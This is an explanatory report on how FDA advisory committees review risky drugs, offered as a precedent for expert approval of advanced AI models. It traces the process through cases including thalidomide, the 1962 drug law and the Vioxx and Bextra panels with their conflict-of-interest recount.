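# FDA advisory committees as a precedent for expert approval of risky products

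## What an FDA advisory committee is and how it reaches a vote

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the United States agency that decides whether companies may sell new drugs, vaccines and many medical devices. Its own staff review the applications. For some applications, the agency also convenes an advisory committee, a standing panel of outside experts who hear the evidence in public, discuss it and often vote on whether the product should go on sale. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. The agency has about 30 of these committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They have worked under the same federal law since 1972. Their public record is therefore useful to anyone who wants outside experts to judge a risky product, such as an advanced AI model, before its release.

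### What the company must prove

The company applying for approval, called the sponsor, must supply the evidence, starting with laboratory and animal tests. Under the drug statute in the U.S. Code (2020), the sponsor may begin a human trial 30 days after filing its safety information, and the FDA can stop a trial that puts participants at unreasonable risk by issuing a "clinical hold". Once the trials are complete, the sponsor applies to sell the drug for a stated use.

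The statute lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse to approve a drug. The agency must refuse if tests show that the drug is unsafe. It must also refuse if the tests were inadequate or leave too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, so gaps in the evidence count against the sponsor. For effectiveness, the law requires "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. One such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. Poor manufacturing controls and a misleading label are also grounds for refusal. If none of the grounds applies, the agency must approve the drug.

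FDA staff check the design of a drug's trials, the results, the factory methods and the wording of the label. The statute gives no figure for how safe a drug must be, and most effective drugs harm some of the people who take them. The review therefore ends in a benefit-risk judgement, which is a decision about whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms for the intended users. Reviewers can agree on all the trial data and still disagree on this judgement. Congress has told the FDA to use a structured framework for making it, but has also said that the framework does not alter the criteria for approval.

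### Why only some applications go to a committee

The FDA is usually not required to consult outside experts about a drug and usually does not, as CBS News' *Under Trump, FDA seeks to abandon expert reviews of new drugs* reported in 2025. According to the FDA, the director of the division that reviews the application normally decides whether to consult them. The FDA's 2008 draft guidance on convening meetings lists three reasons to call one, any of which is generally enough: great public interest, controversy, or a need for expertise that the agency lacks. Typical cases in the guidance include a product that is the first of its kind, risks and benefits of similar size, doubts about a trial's design, and serious disagreement among the FDA's own scientists.

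By law, if the FDA has never approved a drug's active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not.

The direct cost of a committee is small. FDA's *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (August 2026) put the cancer drug panel's yearly budget at $286,942, of which $39,090 goes to the members. The budget covers less than half of one staff post, so it almost certainly excludes the hours that reviewers and companies spend preparing for meetings. CBS News reported that George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, cited this preparation as a reason for ending meetings on individual drugs. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, replied that the agency's staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide.

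Because of this filter, committees see an unusual sample of applications. A panel that is often split or wrong may be a poor panel, or it may have received cases that any group of experts would have found difficult.

### Who sits on a committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the outside panels that advise federal agencies. It formalised the older practice of consulting experts, as WYSO's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) recounts, and its openness rules let the public watch the meetings. Congress created some FDA committees by statute. Others exist at the agency's discretion, including the cancer panel, whose charter the FDA must renew every two years with a written finding that the panel serves the public interest.

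The cancer committee's charter provides for at least 13 voting members, while the two committees that deal with opioids have 11 core voting members each. Members are mostly specialists in the relevant branch of medicine, along with some statisticians, and serve for up to four years. The FDA publishes calls for nominations, and people may nominate themselves, but the commissioner or a delegate makes the appointments. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) describes a new call issued in autumn 2026. Most standing members become "special government employees", which makes them subject to federal conflict-of-interest rules.

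The FDA can also add temporary voting members for a single meeting when the standing panel lacks some expertise. GAO looked at 17 meetings of the two opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, some of them joint, and found that the FDA had invited about 29 members on average, although the committees together have only 22 core voting members. The FDA therefore chooses some of the voters after it knows which product they will review, which can fill a gap in expertise but could also tilt the vote.

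A few seats belong to people who speak for a group:

- The consumer representative has a vote on some committees, including the two on opioids as GAO describes them. The 2026 cancer charter makes the seat non-voting.
- The patient representative usually joins as a temporary member, chosen to fit the disease under discussion. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reviewed nearly 240 meetings held between 2013 and 2022 and found an average of one patient and one consumer representative at each, according to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026).
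- The industry representative takes part in the discussion without a vote. Since April 2025 the FDA has barred employees of the companies it regulates from membership, except where a statute requires an industry seat or nobody else has the expertise, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA moves to block biopharma employees from serving on advisory committees* reported.

### A meeting from notice to vote

The FDA announces a meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 15 days ahead. The sponsor and the agency's reviewers each write a briefing document. In 2008 the agency committed to posting this material at least two business days before a meeting, double the earlier lead time, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Offers Criteria For Convening Advisory Committees In Draft Guidance* (2008). Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*, a designated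 federal employee must approve the agenda and attend the meeting. The chair, who is a committee member, runs the meeting and makes sure there is time for discussion.

A July 2026 meeting on deramiocel gives an idea of how such a day goes. Deramiocel is a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting condition. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns* summarises the briefing documents in which the reviewers gave their position before the meeting. They concluded that the main trial had missed its primary goal. They also found no significant difference from placebo in how well the heart pumped, and could not identify any subgroup of patients who might benefit.

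The meeting begins with presentations, usually the sponsor's and then the agency's, and members question both sides. Capricor argued that the trial showed a benefit under a revised statistical plan. The FDA's reviewers kept to the analysis the company had specified beforehand. Any trial can be analyzed in many ways, and one or two of those analyses may show a benefit by luck. Fixing the plan in advance guards against choosing them.

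The committee then holds an open public hearing, where anyone with relevant information or views may ask to speak. The opioid meetings that GAO studied each had about eight such presentations. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose financial ties but cannot require it. One speaker at the deramiocel meeting was Mindy Leffler, a consultant whose son had received the therapy in an earlier trial. She told BioSpace for its article *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* that his heart function had been declining before treatment and was stable five years later. One patient's history cannot establish what would have happened without the drug, but it shows members how a refusal would affect a family, which trial tables leave out.

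After the hearing the members discuss the evidence, which takes up much of the day for most products. They then vote on a yes-or-no question written by the FDA. Members used to vote aloud in turn, but since August 2007 they have all voted at once. Each member explains their vote afterwards. A majority of those present decides, and any member may file a minority report. The vote on deramiocel was 9–3 against. Several members said the findings depended too much on the choice of statistical method. Capricor's chief executive was unpersuaded and did not rule out legal action over the FDA's analysis.

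The same committee met the next day to consider RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma. The reviewers were again critical, calling the main trial "not interpretable", yet the committee voted 10–3 in favour. Members evidently do not just repeat the staff's opinion, though a vote cannot settle which group read the RP1 data correctly.

### What the FDA can do with the vote

The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter that a committee has considered. The FDA can approve the product as the sponsor proposed or with restrictions, such as a narrower group of patients, a stronger warning or a programme to control the drug's risks. It can also refuse approval by sending a "complete response letter", which explains what is wrong with the application and may ask for more data or a new trial.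 A refusal need not be final. For example, the FDA had turned RP1 down twice before the July 2026 meeting.

An override is an FDA decision to approve or reject a product against the majority vote of its committee. In 2025 the agency approved the bladder cancer drug Zusduri after a 5–4 vote against it. It approved Blenrep, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in a drug combination that the committee had voted down 5–3, but not in one voted down 7–1. It rejected SI-6603, an injection for leg pain from a slipped disc, after a favourable vote. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* lists all three as disagreements, although the majorities against Zusduri and the approved Blenrep combination were narrow.

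### Surrogates, warnings and two kinds of error

Many disputes in committee are about what a trial measured. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. One used in cancer trials is "progression-free survival", the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Sponsors often use it because it gives an answer sooner than overall survival does. In April 2026 the cancer committee voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant, whose trial relied on this measure. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, told McKenzie in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that some members became "fixated" on the missing survival benefit. The company and the FDA had both said at the start that the trial was too small to detect one.

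Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on its effect on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint, and the sponsor must run a later trial to confirm the benefit. For instance, a cancer drug might win accelerated approval because it shrinks tumours, before the sponsor knows whether patients live longer.

A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label. Antidepressants carry one about suicidal thoughts in children and young adults. Drugs with a boxed warning stay on sale, and doctors prescribe them with more care.

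Regulators make an error of commission when they approve a product they should have refused, and an error of omission when they refuse or delay one they should have approved. With deramiocel, approval would expose boys with a fatal disease to a useless treatment if it does nothing for the heart, but refusal would deprive them of an effective one if it works.

Approving a harmful drug is an easier error to detect than keeping a good one off the market. A harmful drug leads to injured patients, reports and sometimes a withdrawal, but people who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market do not know who they are. Researchers therefore measure errors of commission far more often, though even these require a rough rule. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a *Management Science* study of 563 committee meetings, counts an error whenever a drug that a committee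 had recommended later left the market for reasons of safety or efficacy, or received a boxed warning. Counting boxed warnings is debatable, because a warning may concern a rare harm that no trial of normal size could have detected, and the drug may still have deserved approval.

### Why the evidence on committees can conflict

Researchers have studied the committees through the histories of single drugs, counts of votes and decisions, the 2007 change in voting procedure, meeting transcripts, members' financial disclosures, and safety records after approval. A high rate of agreement between votes and decisions might mean that the FDA listens to its advisers, or that both groups read the same briefing documents and reached the same view independently. Safety records cover only products that reached the market. A case history can trace how a bad decision came about, but people tend to write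 case histories about disasters rather than successes.

The measured rate of disagreement between the FDA and an advisory committee depends on whether a researcher counts meetings or votes. According to the FDA's August 2026 renewal notice for its cancer committee, the members met three times in two years and discussed seven applications, one of which led to two votes. The notice still lists the committee's advice on Zusduri and Blenrep as under review, although the FDA had approved both drugs by the end of 2025. Anyone who relied on the notice alone would miss these two overrides.

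## Thalidomide: one reviewer who withheld approval

In September 1960 Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati, applied to the FDA to sell a sleeping pill called thalidomide under the brand name Kevadon. The drug was already a success in Europe. West Germans took a million doses a day that year, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Three FDA employees reviewed the application. The medical reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had joined the agency on 1 August. She was still withholding approval in November 1961, when German reports linked thalidomide with babies who had missing or stunted limbs. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power*, called her refusal "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation, according to Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of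 FDA* (2010).

### Approval by default

In 1938, after an untested medicine called elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. According to an account of the law from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, an application took effect after sixty days unless the FDA rejected it, which the agency could do only on limited grounds. In her own account of the case, published by the FDA, Kelsey wrote that reviewers got a reminder about each application on the fifty-ninth day, because a drug would be approved by default if they forgot its file. She understood that one drug had been approved this way.

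Reviewers could avoid this by declaring an application incomplete, though they had to list its deficiencies. If the company answered them, the sixty days began again. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, put the statutory maximum for a review at 180 days, but Merrell's application stayed open for about 18 months.

### From poor data to nerve damage to pregnancy

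Kelsey's supervisors gave her thalidomide because she was new and they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. All three reviewers found faults in the application. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of German documents. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, thought the animal results looked good but questioned how well the drug was absorbed. Animals absorbed it poorly, so their survival on large doses was weak evidence of safety. Kelsey reviewed about thirty doctors' reports, most of which were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

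On 10 November 1960, as the first sixty days ran out, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, the animal and human studies both had gaps, and the company had not looked at long-term safety. By her account, the question of pregnancy came up only months later.

The first sign of actual harm was a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. A doctor, Leslie Florence, reported that patients who took thalidomide for a long time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that was sometimes severe and possibly permanent. The journal reached the FDA late, and Kelsey came across the letter in late January or early February. European labels already carried a warning about the side effect, but the FDA did not know that. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, had also seen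 the letter but did not mention it until Kelsey asked him. In May 1961 she wrote to him that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage without "forthrightly" disclosing it. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent but, as Kelsey remembered it, could not establish anything.

The nerve damage made Kelsey ask about pregnancy. If a few months on the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure might also harm a fetus. Other recent cases had alerted FDA doctors to this kind of risk. The antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and hormones that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey had also studied quinine in embryos. Merrell had tested thalidomide only late in pregnancy and was unwilling to do another study, although it offered to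 put a warning on the label. Kelsey suspected some harm to the child but was not thinking of missing limbs.

Meanwhile Murray pursued her with calls, letters and visits. Companies then took access to FDA officials for granted, but the FDA historian John Swann told UChicago Medicine that Merrell "took it up a notch". The company wanted thalidomide on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and argued that it was safer than barbiturates because people could not kill themselves with it. In September 1961 Merrell brought its clinical investigators to a conference, where they criticised the FDA until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. They realised that nobody had the data. Murray answered that so many people were taking thalidomide that any problem would already have come to light.

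On 30 November he told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug. Kelsey admitted that she was "very surprised". Merrell stopped its American trials and withdrew the application on 8 March 1962.

### The patients who received it anyway

The FDA had kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, but thousands of Americans still took it. The 1938 law exempted drugs that companies sent to "qualified" investigators for testing, and in practice nobody supervised the tests. Merrell used the exemption to run something close to a sales campaign, in which its representatives told doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much with records.

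*Suffer the Children*, a book quoted in HuffPost's *Part II*, reports that 1,267 doctors received 2,528,412 thalidomide tablets and gave them to some 20,000 patients. Time's *Medicine* put the number of doctors at 1,231 in 1962, up from earlier estimates of about 100. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

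The FDA learned of this late. In December 1961, Merrell sent its first warning only to the thirty or forty investigators it had named in its application. The agency asked for a complete list of investigators in April 1962, shortly after Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist, returned from Germany and showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. Merrell did not report that its recall was complete until 20 July, almost eight months after the German withdrawal.

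Kelsey recalled 17 affected children in the United States. The FDA linked ten of them to trial supplies and at least seven to tablets their mothers had obtained abroad. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia attributes all 17 to the American trials, but Kelsey's breakdown is more likely to be right because she took part in the investigation. She did not think the count was complete. Records were poor, some women never knew what they had taken, and nobody could count the miscarriages. A survivors' group goes further in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, claiming that several American companies had given out unmarked samples for more than five years. It cites the writer Jennifer Vanderbes.

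Canada, with about a tenth of the American population, had licensed thalidomide, and Time reported at least 56 cases there. If the FDA had also approved the drug and cases had occurred at the same rate, the United States would have had several hundred.

### How much did Kelsey foresee?

Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, said the FDA's objections were "really on theoretical grounds", because there was no evidence that the drug was safe. Her account is more modest than the usual story, in which an expert saw a danger that everyone else had missed. She recognised bad data and did not accept the drug's popularity in Europe as a substitute for good data.

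That took skill, and Kelsey had some help. According to KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), her husband Ellis, a pharmacologist outside the FDA, wrote her a memo on Merrell's evidence in December 1960. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) notes Carpenter's view that Kelsey belonged to a team using new professional standards, which accounts of her as a hero tend to leave out. Kelsey also called the result a team effort, although the three reviewers worked in separate parts of the agency and, in her words, "were not much of a team". Since each of them found problems, an ordinary reviewer would probably also have sent back the first version of the application, but it is less clear that one would still have been holding out a year later.

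Merrell's poor application made it easier for Kelsey to withhold approval. She thought the company had expected a "pushover" and had not bothered to recruit the best investigators. A more careful company might have run decent trials in adults who were not pregnant, shown that the pill worked, and won approval with a warning about nerve damage. Even with its poor application, Merrell came close to approval. By the autumn of 1961 it was discussing label warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy with the FDA and was willing to print both, but it never quite satisfied the agency's demands "for one reason or another". If they had agreed on the wording in October, the drug could have been on sale before the news arrived from Germany.

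Thalidomide would have gone on the market by default if the FDA had missed a deadline, which could easily have happened with only about a dozen medical officers for new drugs, some of them half-time. But once a reviewer objected, the company had to supply the missing evidence. Kelsey never had to show that thalidomide was dangerous, and before November 1961 she could not have shown that it harmed a fetus. The power to keep asking for data probably mattered more than any foresight about birth defects, though it took a stubborn reviewer to keep using it.

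A committee might have done better or worse. An application that failed in chemistry, pharmacology or clinical evidence could not go forward, so each reviewer had something like a veto. A majority vote is easier to pass. A panel that met for one day in early 1961 would have seen a popular drug with low toxicity in animals and a single letter about nerve damage, and it could well have recommended approval with a warning. Kelsey had more than a year to receive new facts. On the other hand, Merrell's conference suggests that one good question can change a group's mind, even when the company has picked its members. A panel would also have been harder to pressure than one official whose signature was on every letter.

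One case is not enough to show which arrangement is better, especially one that people remember because it ended well. An advisory committee eventually considered thalidomide in September 1997, as a treatment for skin lesions from a complication of leprosy, and recommended approval. The evidence by then included controlled trials in which at least 70–80% of patients responded, compared with about 25% on placebo, according to FDA (1998).

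### The 1962 law and the first expert panels

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and exaggerated claims, and his reform bill was in trouble. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page as the "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Kefauver's own subcommittee had supplied the story, which Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, calls "a carefully timed leak". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

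The old law had kept thalidomide off the market, so the best-known changes did not correct a failure in that case. Congress removed the time limit, so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's positive approval, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective. Other parts of the reform dealt more directly with what had gone wrong at Merrell. They required safety data to be filed before a human trial and gave the FDA the power to stop one. A late addition by Senator Jacob Javits required patients' consent, after the FDA's survey of Merrell's doctors had found that many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

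The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs already on sale. Between 3,000 and 4,000 had entered the market from 1938 to 1962 on evidence of safety alone, far more than the FDA's small staff could easily reassess. James Goddard, the new commissioner, asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and its research council began the Drug Efficacy Study in April 1966, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013). Panels of outside experts evaluated the drugs and sent their reports to a policy committee, which passed them to the FDA. The reports then appeared verbatim in the Federal Register, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*.

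Jason Schwartz's *Fifty Years of Expert Advice* (2016) traces the FDA's routine use of outside panels to this study. The agency had convened a Citizens Advisory Committee in 1955, but that committee's task was to assess how the FDA administered the law. The historian Dominique Tobbell found that drug companies in the 1960s urged academic physicians to help set up an advisory body on drug policy, as a way around the companies' political challenges in Washington. By mid-1992 the FDA had 41 standing technical committees, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992).

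### Did the stricter law cost useful drugs?

The number of drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the American market fell from an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman set out to show that the 1962 law caused the fall and that patients were worse off as a result.

He first estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. In his model, they aim for a number of drug formulas that depends on the expected size of the market, and each year they close part of the gap between that target and the number they already have:

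new drugs in a year = *k* × (target number − existing number)

He measured market size by prescriptions sold and spending on doctors. Data for 1948–62 gave a *k* of about 0.67, meaning that companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than actually appeared. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

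Peltzman doubted that the fall in new drugs after 1962 had mainly spared patients useless ones. He reasoned that doctors and patients would gradually abandon a useless drug, yet demand for drugs introduced before 1962 had hardly declined as they aged. He also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to identify drugs that might not work or offered no advantage over something cheaper. He found grounds to doubt 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He estimated that the money wasted on such drugs fell from $17.3 million a year before the law to $3.4 million after it, a saving much smaller than the value of the good drugs he believed patients had lost. He put the net cost of the law at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, and thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

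The decline is hard to dispute, but the estimate of its cost is weaker. Peltzman's model uses only 15 yearly observations, and he attributes the whole shortfall to the law, although the thalidomide scandal could have made companies and doctors more cautious under any rules. The share of doubtful drugs in the AMA data fell from 20% to about 10%, but Peltzman gave this little weight because a difference of that size could arise by chance about 7% of the time. He also left out most combination products, as he acknowledged in a footnote. The AMA was especially critical of these products, and they made up about 80% of a category that fell from 298 launches a year to 94, so his estimate may miss much of the waste that the law prevented. His article does not cover drug safety either, so his result would be the same even if the law had prevented a second thalidomide.

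*The Drug Regulatory System of the United States Food and Drug Administration*, an article defending the law against calls for repeal, credits the amendments with raising the standards of clinical testing and making manufacturers more accountable. Better testing matters for Peltzman's argument about demand because doctors often cannot tell from their own patients whether a drug works, and a useless one can keep selling for years.

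Critics also pointed to drugs that Americans received late. From 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. The same article credits new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division with helping to clear the backlog, though the law had not changed. Asterisk's reviewer, a former FDA employee, writes that the agency has been the fastest in the world in recent years, with more staff, paid for by company fees. The requirement to prove effectiveness is still in force, so much of the old delay must have come from how the FDA ran its reviews. Faster reviews do not answer Peltzman's larger complaint that companies never developed some drugs because the trials cost too much.

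## Safety alarms about drugs already on sale: Vioxx and Avandia

Merrell had to satisfy the FDA before it could sell thalidomide, but once a drug is on sale, the agency needs a case for removing it, and patients may already depend on the drug. FDA committees faced this problem with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in September 2004, and Avandia, a diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline. Researchers suspected both drugs of causing heart attacks.

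Thalidomide caused a rare and striking injury that doctors could connect with a pill. But older people with arthritis or diabetes often have heart attacks anyway, so reports from doctors cannot reveal a small increase caused by a drug. Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), noted in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that the risk from Vioxx and similar drugs became apparent only through large, long trials and large studies of patient records.

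### Why a painkiller might cause heart attacks

Ibuprofen, naproxen and other older anti-inflammatory painkillers block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 removes some of the stomach's protection, so these drugs can cause ulcers and serious bleeding. Companies designed Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra to block COX-2 while mostly sparing COX-1.

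The suspected heart risk comes from the same design. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which causes them to clump. Blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which stops the clumping. A drug that blocks only COX-2 therefore lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so clots may form more easily.

If COX-2 selectivity explained the extra risk, low-dose aspirin should cancel that risk, because aspirin blocks COX-1 in platelets. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that several studies had not shown this effect, and they doubted the explanation.

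### Two trials of Vioxx

In the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, 16 patients on Vioxx had a perforation, obstruction or severe bleed in the upper gut, compared with 37 on naproxen. Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred in 45 patients on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen. The Vioxx group therefore had 21 fewer patients with serious gut complications but 26 more with serious clotting events. Heart attacks alone affected 20 patients on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, or about 0.5% and 0.1%.

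VIGOR had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. For this to explain the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five of them, far more than aspirin does.

The APPROVe trial removed this ambiguity by comparing 25 mg of Vioxx with placebo in people with a history of colon polyps. Serious clotting events occurred in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, that is 15.0 events on Vioxx and 7.8 on placebo, a difference of about seven. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

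The two groups' results seemed to differ only after 18 months, which suggested that shorter use might be safe. The journal later corrected the statistical test behind this claim, so the evidence that shorter use was safe was weaker than it looked in 2004.

### David Graham's testimony

In November 2004 David Graham, a drug safety official with 20 years at the FDA, told the Senate Finance Committee how the agency had handled Vioxx. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* describes a study he worked on with the health provider Kaiser Permanente, which compared Vioxx with Celebrex. The risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on large doses of Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on small doses.

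Graham concluded that nobody should take the high dose. He said managers then pressed him to change this conclusion, partly because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Eight days before the withdrawal, one of the managers called the study "a scientific rumor".

He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30–40% of the victims had probably died. He reached this range by applying the risks found in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to American use of the drug. His own study, which compared Vioxx with Celebrex, had put the number at nearly 28,000. That figure would be too low if Celebrex also damages the heart, and the higher range could be wrong if the trial patients differed from ordinary users. The true number could easily be in the tens of thousands, but it is hard to be more exact.

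Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and he said it treated a drug as safe until someone could show harm with 95% certainty. His statistics were loose, because a result that narrowly misses the usual threshold does not mean a 90% chance of harm. But he was right that approval reverses the burden of proof. Missing safety data count against a company before approval, but afterwards they can help keep its drug on sale.

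Graham's superior at the FDA and the manufacturers disputed his warnings about other drugs, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. In a statement for the same hearing, Psaty (2004) proposed a more practical remedy: large, long trials early in the approval process, with enough high-risk patients, and further studies soon after approval.

### The February 2005 meeting

The FDA convened its arthritis and drug safety committees for three days to review the whole class of COX-2 inhibitors. It had first invited only two members of the safety committee, then invited all of them, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA COX-2 Review Will Include Input From Furberg*. It also dropped one safety committee member, Curt Furberg, and later invited him back. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Member Removed from Review of COX-2 Inhibitors* reported that an FDA official had said Furberg could hardly be objective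 after publishing his view. Two votes were so close that these decisions about who attended could have changed the result.

All 32 voting members agreed that Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They then voted on whether the balance of benefits and risks supported selling each drug in the United States. Celebrex passed 31–1, Bextra 17–13 with two abstentions, and Vioxx 17–15.

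Rheumatologists, who treat arthritis, tipped the close votes towards keeping the drugs, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Now Reviewing Panel's Nod to COX-2s*. They saw patients in severe pain and wanted a range of treatments to try. The cardiologist Steven Nissen opposed Vioxx because of signs of heart failure and its effects on blood pressure. Alastair Wood, the chair, voted against Vioxx and Bextra, and said Bextra had a clear risk and no proven benefit for the stomach.

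These judgements depend partly on which harm seems worse, and more trial data cannot settle that. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that cardiologists and gastroenterologists at a committee meeting had argued over whether a heart attack was worse than a bleeding or perforated gut.

Members also disagreed about whether doctors would prescribe the drugs carefully. The panel supported Vioxx but advised dropping the 50 mg dose, using only the lowest dose and limiting treatment to short periods. Arthur Levin, who ran a consumer group, said he voted no partly because he doubted that the FDA could restrict a drug to suitable patients, as quoted in Healio's *Merck stands by rofecoxib recall action* (2012). A member could therefore agree with the majority about who should take a drug and still vote against its sale. The panel never voted on the restrictions, and Jenkins and Seligman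 described members' advice on them as often contradictory.

### The recount without ten members

A week later the *New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 members had recently consulted for Merck, Pfizer (which made Celebrex and Bextra) or Novartis (which wanted to sell a similar drug). The ten had voted 9–1 for both Bextra and Vioxx. Without them, the panel would have opposed Bextra by 12–8 and Vioxx by 14–8, according to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*. According to another account of the same disclosures, all ten supported Bextra, which would make the count without them 13–7 against the drug. Celebrex would have passed easily without their votes.

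On Vioxx, nine of the ten members with reported ties voted yes, compared with eight of the other 22. That gap is too large to dismiss as luck, since ten members picked at random would have included at least nine yes voters only about 0.6% of the time.

Money is only one possible reason for the gap. Drug companies often hire rheumatologists to advise on arthritis drugs, and rheumatologists also had clinical reasons for wanting these drugs available. A fairer test would compare rheumatologists with and without ties, but the published totals do not separate them. The votes on a Merck drug and a Pfizer drug were nearly identical, so there is little sign that members were favoring a client over its rival, although a favorable view of the whole class would have helped all three companies.

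Another limitation of the recount is that it removes ten votes and changes nothing else. If the FDA had excluded these members, it might have replaced them with other specialists who shared their views. On the other hand, the ten took part in three days of discussion, and members at that time voted aloud in turn, so the ten could have influenced colleagues whose votes remain in the recount. The recount shows that the majorities for Bextra and Vioxx depended on members with reported ties, but not that these members would have voted differently without those ties.

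The NZ Herald reported that the FDA replied that it had screened everyone under its usual ethics rules. Those rules had allowed paid consultants to vote, but the agency had initially excluded Furberg for stating an opinion. Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007.

### Where the FDA departed from the vote

The agency announced its decisions in April 2005.

| Drug | Panel's vote on sale | Recount without the ten | Outcome |
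|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 for | Still strongly for | Stayed on sale with a boxed warning |
| Bextra | 17–13 for, 2 abstentions | 12–8 against | Pfizer withdrew it at the FDA's request |
| Vioxx | 17–15 for | 14–8 against | Already withdrawn, and Merck did not bring it back |

The FDA overrode the majority on Bextra because of severe skin reactions as well as heart risk. Jenkins and Seligman said they had no data showing that Bextra was worse for the heart than similar painkillers. But the FDA had received seven reports of deaths from the skin reactions, and doctors could not predict which patients would react. No study had shown an advantage over other drugs, and more than 20 alternatives were available. The agency's reasons were much the same as those several members had given for voting no.

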